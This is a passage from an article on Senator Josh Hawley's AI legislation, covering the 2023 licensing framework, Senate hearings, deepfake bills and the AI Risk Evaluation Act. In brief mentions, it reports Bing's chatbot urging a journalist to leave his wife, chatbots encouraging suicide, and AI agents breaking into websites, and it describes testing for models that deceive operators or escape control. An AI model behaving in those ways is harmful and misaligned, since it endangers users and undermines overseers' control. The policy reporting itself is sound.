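The senators left most of the hard questions open. The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license but sets no threshold, so a developer with a somewhat weaker model could not tell whether it needed one. The framework does not specify whether a company needs permission to train a model, to release it or to use it. An applicant must have a testing program, but the text does not require the model to pass. Read literally, the audit power covers only "companies seeking licenses", which might leave out those that already have one. The senators did not mention penalties, funding or the power to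 revoke a license, and they left out Russell's idea of forcing dangerous systems off the market.

The second part, on legal accountability, is closest to what Hawley had asked for in May. People harmed by AI could sue, the oversight body could bring enforcement actions, and Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Congress would also prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. The third part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. Hawley's principles had also called for a ban on AI imports from China, but the framework doesn't include one.

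The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate the models. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI, providers would watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The last part, on consumers and children, would require companies to tell people when AI is making important decisions about them. It would give people a right to human review of those decisions, and give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data. It would also set "strict limits" on generative AI for children, which is vaguer than Hawley's June proposal to stop companies from offering it to them.

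### Children, jobs and China

Four days later, on September 12, the subcommittee held a hearing on the framework with Microsoft president Brad Smith; William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith called the framework a strong step in the right direction and said that licensing was "indispensable in certain high risk scenarios". Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public, a day before technology leaders were to meet senators privately, and then questioned him far more harshly than the other two witnesses (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

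Microsoft let children use its Bing chatbot from about age 13. Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the age limit and verifying ages. Smith declined, saying an eighth grader might use such a tool to learn algebra. Hawley reminded him that the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith said the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. Hawley said this worried him because Microsoft would be learning from its failures with children. "I don't want 13 year olds to be your Guinea pig," he said. Smith said this was why there should be a licensing obligation, and Hawley pointed out that there wasn't one yet.

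Smith had predicted that AI would take over drive-through orders, a job he said involved no creativity. Hawley asked whether losing such jobs was really progress, since they are often a young person's first. Smith said he had made a forecast without calling it good or bad, and agreed that digital technology had widened the gap between people with and without degrees since the 1990s. Hawley also wanted Microsoft to close its research centers in China. Smith said the country brought in only about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley replied that the company could then afford to leave. Hawley suggested that thousands of people moved between Chinese state bodies and Microsoft, which Smith denied.

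These sharp questions hardly touched the licensing system that Hawley had just endorsed. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what exactly would need a license and who would have to get it. Smith mostly described a license to deploy. The maker of a new model would get it certified before release, as Boeing must before an airline can fly its planes, and would also tell the oversight body when a large training run began and ended. Smith admitted that it would be hard to decide which models should need a license. Only a handful were like GPT-4, he said, but a much smaller open model that did just four things well might be dangerous if one of them was helping to design a virus.

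### Capture, again

The framework partly answers Hawley's own objection. Its conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for officials to move back and forth between the regulator and the companies. They would do less about the other route to capture, where a regulator depends on companies for technical knowledge and gradually adopts their view of what is reasonable. Smith's comparison with Boeing is unfortunate here, because the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

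Private lawsuits are the stronger safeguard. Blumenthal had argued this in July, saying that agencies often become captives of industry and that private rights of action were a very good check on them. A court can hear a case even if the regulator is lax. But licensing can also weaken lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits over its safety, because the statute behind those approvals bars states from adding requirements. An AI company could make a similar argument if Congress wrote a similar clause, or could at least tell a jury that the government had found its precautions adequate. To prevent this, Hawley and Blumenthal would have needed to state in the framework that a license is no defense, and they didn't.

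Critics also feared that licensing would protect the biggest companies. A company like Microsoft can absorb the cost of audits and paperwork far more easily than a startup can, and Smith himself said that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it. Licensing could therefore lead to the outcome Hawley feared, with AI in the hands of two or three corporations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported licensing, proposed specific thresholds in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), along with a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. This would spare most small developers at first. But the group also wanted the thresholds to account for better algorithms, which let developers achieve the same ability with less computing power, so over time the rules would cover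 cheaper models and smaller companies.

Open models are harder to accommodate. The maker of an open model cannot monitor everyone who downloads it, and anyone can retrain it afterward. Bengio thought this was a reason to stop releasing the largest ones. Amodei took a more moderate view in July, saying that the risks of the open models released so far were relatively limited but that he worried about where they were heading. A high threshold would fit his view fairly well because it would exclude most open models, though it would also miss the small but dangerous model that Smith described.

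Dally doubted that the government could control the creation of models. The parameters of even a very large model fit on a USB drive, he said, and developers who could not build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. He thought regulators could effectively control only how models are used. He also dismissed AI that escapes human control as science fiction, a judgment that looks much worse after the AI agent break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026. His practical point still matters, but mainly for foreign and secret developers. A company that wants to sell a model to Americans has to do so openly, so a deployment license requirement would cover it.

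It was also unclear what the licensing body would test for. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, argued that the government first had to define AI safety, responsibility and harm. Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests, said that without good ways to measure danger any regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Hartzog considered audits and certifications half measures that companies turn into box-checking, and he wanted liability for bad design and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition. He still praised the framework for combining several tools. On balance, the licensing plan was workable for a few very large models if Congress paid for real expertise, but much less convincing for the wide range of high-risk uses that the senators had also included.

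Altman suggested licensing at the May 2023 hearing but has since turned against it. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead, and he asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. His reversal is some evidence against the suspicion that licensing would mainly benefit OpenAI, though a leading company may prefer licensing to a patchwork of rules and still prefer having no license at all.

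### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The senators did not turn the framework into a bill before that Congress ended. The framework's nearest successor is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. The department would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure, or seriously damage civil liberties, competition or the labor market. Its testers would include experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and much of the work would be classified.

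The bill sets the numerical threshold that the framework lacked. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so GPT-4, the framework's own example, would fall outside the bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This keeps the decision with elected officials but makes the threshold slow to change, and as algorithms improve, developers will be able to build more dangerous systems without reaching it.

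Developers of covered systems would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could release a covered system, including an open one, without complying. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would require developers to cooperate with testing, but their systems would not have to pass. A company could lawfully release a model that failed every test, as long as it had given the department what it asked for. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the program as testing before a model can reach the market, which sounds like licensing, but the bill includes licensing only as something the department might recommend. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress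 a plan for permanent oversight, with standards and licensing requirements based on the test results, and then update it every year. It would also have to develop options, which could include nationalization, for managing superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

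In practice the difference might be smaller. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for the department to finish a test, so officials could delay a release by asking for more. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary posted on an industrial security blog, called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new money. That is a serious weakness, given Blumenthal's own warning in 2023 about underfunded agencies.

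Hawley and Blumenthal also dropped the framework's protections against regulatory capture. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rules for the testers. It also has no private right of action, which appears instead in the AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's separate liability bill. Capture would do less harm here than in a licensing body, because the department could not deny a rival company a license. But a captured department could still write reassuring reports, and Congress would rely on them to decide whether to do more.

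The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for a vote, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about the companies' products. Solender (2026) identified the bill as S. 2938 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote. The next day, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluations, along with binding safety standards, which S. 2938 would leave for later.

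Other senators were negotiating a separate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would let the government stop the release of unsafe models, a power closer to the licensing proposed in 2023 than anything in S. 2938. It would also override state AI laws. Both proposals faced obstacles. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for acting before the elections as "essentially shut".

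## Hearings and bills of 2024

At the start of 2024, Cruz had just blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill, and Hawley's framework was still only an outline. The subcommittee held three more hearings on AI that year, on journalism, election deepfakes and the safety practices of AI companies. Hawley was also a sponsor of two narrower bills on deepfakes, one of which passed the Senate.

### Who pays for the news

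At the January 10 hearing, publishers complained that AI companies had trained their models on news articles without permission or payment. The companies relied on fair use, a US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of a work without the owner's consent. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said fair use was for criticism, parody and research, and that AI companies were using his magazines' work to draw away their readers. Danielle Coffey, who represented more than 2,200 publications, said the industry's revenue had halved in a decade (Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024)).

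Hawley said that AI's enthusiasts were mostly in Congress and among lobbyists, and that he had yet to meet a Missourian who supported it without reservation. He then asked how Congress could set up a licensing system that respected copyright. Lynch wanted Congress to declare that using publishers' content in a model's training or answers is not fair use. He thought the market could then handle licensing, as it does in music, where organizations such as ASCAP license the work of both small and famous songwriters.

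Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, disagreed. He said that journalists themselves depend on fair use, and that a rule requiring permission for every use could hurt them and small open-source projects. He added that the first federal copyright act, in 1790, did not cover newspapers, and that a 1792 law let editors exchange papers by post for free. The publishers' side was divided on whether a new law was needed. Curtis LeGeyt, of the National Association of Broadcasters, thought one might be premature, since existing law could be enough if it clearly applied to AI.

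Hawley wanted ordinary people, including bloggers and "the working mom at home", to be able to protect their work and data. His remark on deepfakes is hard to reconcile with his belief in lawsuits. "Go file a legal suit?" he asked. "Most people don't have money for that" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images*, 2024). Lynch similarly told Blumenthal that small publishers could go out of business before a case ended. Class actions and fixed damages would make such suits more affordable, but the Section 230 bill, which Hawley promoted again that day, provided for neither.

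Lynch said Condé Nast had received nothing from AI companies. In August 2024 the company signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI without help from Congress. The deal weakens the case for an urgent new law, at least for publishers of famous magazines, which have much more bargaining power than local papers.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there got calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. David Scanlan, the state's top election official, described the calls at the April 16 hearing. The state's attorney general estimated their number at between 5,000 and 25,000. Scanlan saw no sign that they had affected the election, as turnout was high, and he said that a human impressionist could have imitated Biden just as well. But he worried about how easily someone with little technical experience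 had made the recording. Blumenthal replied that nobody could know how many people would have voted without the calls.

The other three witnesses ran companies that sell tools for making or detecting synthetic media, so they had a commercial interest in their own advice. Ben Colman of Reality Defender played three fake recordings of Blumenthal's voice. Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI wanted inaudible watermarks in all election audio and a public register of AI-generated election material. Colman objected that people trying to deceive voters will not use software that adds a watermark. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media thought the greater danger was that politicians would dismiss real recordings as fakes.

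Hawley said he agreed with everything in Blumenthal's opening statement and called on the leaders of both parties to bring the AI bills to the floor. "Really, they just need to schedule a vote," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025).

Hawley, whose questions had little to do with elections, asked whether a flood of fake nude pictures was coming. He had read about Francesca Mani, a tenth grader in New Jersey whose classmates had used an app to make such pictures of her and her friends. Colman said the flood had arrived six months earlier, and that 98% of deepfakes were pornographic. Colman wanted the law to make platforms scan uploads for synthetic media, as he said they already had to do for images of child abuse. Federal law actually requires platforms to report child abuse images they find, but not to look for them. Gupta added that scanning would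 miss pictures sent through encrypted messaging apps.

The scanning proposal did not persuade Hawley, who said platforms were already "absolutely awash" in real abuse images. He again proposed letting people sue the companies that make or host this material, as he had to Altman in May 2023. He said Instagram would adopt all kinds of new technology if it feared a billion-dollar verdict.

### Two deepfake bills

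Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in September 2023 with Hawley and two other senators. The bill would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and award damages. News coverage, satire and parody would be exempt.

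The bill would probably have covered the Biden call, but it would have missed some of the cases that most worried the witnesses. Scanlan imagined a fake video of an election official giving voters false information, and Colman imagined a call telling poll workers that their precinct had moved. Neither example involves a candidate's likeness. The bill would also have left out state and local races, where Blumenthal thought the danger was greater because there might be no reporter left to expose a fake. Deceived voters would have had no right to sue.

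FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections* reported that senators disagreed about such rules, mostly along party lines, at an early hearing of the Senate Rules Committee. The committee approved the bill in May 2024 over the opposition of Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, who argued that it would give politicians another way to take down speech they disliked. In July Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass it, but Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected. In September she told the subcommittee that McConnell was "having an issue" with her election bills and that she feared they would not reach the floor in time. The bill expired in January 2025. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced it that March, and it went back to the Rules Committee.

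McConnell's objection looks stronger now. In September 2024 California enacted two laws against election deepfakes, and within a year a federal judge had struck down both, one under the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with Section 230. The federal bill is narrower than the first of those laws, and Congress, unlike a state, can change Section 230, but a court would still closely examine any ban on false political speech. Existing law has not proved a reliable substitute. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden call, of all criminal charges, although federal regulators had fined him $6 million.

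Dick Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act in January 2024 with Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Lindsey Graham, days after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread across the social network X. The bill covered "digital forgeries", which are realistic but fake intimate images of an identifiable person. It would let the person depicted sue anyone who knowingly shared a forgery, or made it in order to share it, and who knew or recklessly ignored that the person had not consented. A successful plaintiff could collect $150,000 without proving a particular loss, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected to an assault, stalking or harassment.

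The bill creates a private right of action, but only for one kind of harm. Its fixed damages also help with the problem Hawley had raised in January, because a lawyer may take a case worth $150,000 from a client who cannot pay in advance. The bill targets the people who make and share the images and leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a network that merely hosts a forgery would normally keep its immunity. Francesca Mani could have sued her classmates, but they probably could not have paid $150,000 in damages.

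The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and it expired in January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and the Senate passed the new version by unanimous consent in January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women on X. The bill then went to the House. Congress had already enacted a different remedy, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, a deadline the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The act's lead sponsor was Ted Cruz, who had said when he blocked Hawley's bill that he preferred targeted changes.

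### The insiders

Four people who had worked at or overseen AI companies testified on September 17. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board until the end of 2023, when the directors fired Altman and then had to reinstate him. William Saunders had researched how to control advanced systems at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta, and Margaret Mitchell had researched AI ethics at Google.

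Toner said outsiders misunderstood how seriously the leading companies took artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person. She said many people inside the companies expected it within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three, and many of them thought it could lead to human extinction. Saunders considered AGI plausible in as little as three years, and put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous in that time at 10% or more. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Mitchell was skeptical of the idea of AGI. She didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean in a machine, and preferred systems built and tested for particular tasks.

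Hawley thanked the witnesses for testifying without the executives' financial interest in a "rosy picture", then used his time to check whether Altman had been truthful. Toner had said publicly that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and Hawley asked her to elaborate. She described how Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it had set up with OpenAI.

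Hawley then read part of Altman's 2023 testimony, which said that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing it, and asked whether this was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but that the real questions were how much testing is enough, who decides, and under what pressure. Her answer was more useful for writing a law than the contradiction Hawley may have hoped for, because a rule that only requires "extensive testing" would let a company keep doing whatever it already does.

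Hawley's last question was about China, which executives and senators had often cited as a reason not to regulate. Toner called it an "all-purpose excuse". She said that China regulates its own AI companies fairly heavily and has trouble getting chips, and that sensible rules might help American companies by making customers trust their products. Hawley hoped the testimony would help Congress write laws that protect people, but he proposed nothing new at this hearing. The details came from Toner, who wanted outside audits, clearer liability and protection for whistleblowers, among other measures.

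Saunders said whistleblowers needed protection because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused would lose their shares. Toner added that existing law mostly protects people who report crimes, while much of what worried employees was legal. In May 2025 Hawley cosponsored a bill by Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, to protect AI workers who report dangers or violations of the law.

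### Why the framework never became a bill

Several witnesses that day endorsed the framework, and Blumenthal thanked Durbin for supporting it too. But he said he wouldn't hold Durbin to supporting a bill, because the text mattered and wasn't ready. "We hope it will be available very, very shortly," he said, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He and Hawley had published the framework a year earlier. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal almost nine months before the hearing, according to Inside Privacy. No bill text appeared before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

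Hawley usually said that AI legislation was not progressing because party leaders would not schedule votes and technology companies resisted anything that might cost them money. Harris supported the point about companies, saying that lobbyists he had dealt with in California tried to kill or weaken every AI bill, often by getting legislators to change "shall" to "may", even while the companies' chief executives were asking for regulation. These obstacles help explain why finished bills stalled, but not why the framework remained an outline, which leaders could not have put to a vote.

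Tactics may partly explain why Hawley kept promoting the Section 230 bill. In February 2024, Roll Call's *AI chatbots should pay for news, bipartisan Senate group says* (2024) observed that the bill might move faster alone than as part of the senators' full set of proposals. Hawley had again promoted it at a Homeland Security Committee hearing on January 17, asking why the biggest companies in history should be "insulated from accountability" when their chatbots encourage suicide (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves* (2024)).

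The licensing plan was also hard to write. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a license would do. Harris compared it to a doctor's or lawyer's license, which the holder can lose for breaking the profession's code. Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, and Harris said that systems shouldn't harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. A regulator could not enforce rules that general. Blumenthal and Hawley would have had to replace them with precise ones, and each choice would probably have lost them some support.

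Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also had no help from Senate leaders. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues published a plan for AI that recommended $32 billion a year for research and left most of the lawmaking to committees. It did not include the licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed. Even so, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and several colleagues turned a framework of their own into a bill. They published the framework in April 2024 and introduced the bill that December, too late for Congress to act. It dealt only with extreme risks such as biological weapons, which must have made it easier to draft.

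### The crime subcommittee

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and early in 2025 Hawley became chair of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He could now choose the subjects of hearings, invite most of the witnesses and open inquiries without Blumenthal's agreement. He still could not put a bill to a vote in the full committee, which Grassley chaired, or on the Senate floor. In July 2025 he held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted books, and in September he heard from parents whose children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, including Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI.

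Hawley's main remedy was still the right to sue, and he kept returning to children, personal data and competition with China. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. It combined his 2023 idea of a property right in data with the publishers' complaint of January 2024. In October 2025 the two senators introduced the GUARD Act to keep AI companions away from minors. It was still awaiting a committee vote in March 2026, when Hawley said he hoped for one soon (Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*). Hawley's seat was not on the ballot in November 2026, because Missouri had re-elected him in 2024. But subcommittee chairs come from the majority party, so he can remain chair in the Congress starting in January 2027 only if Republicans control the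 Senate.
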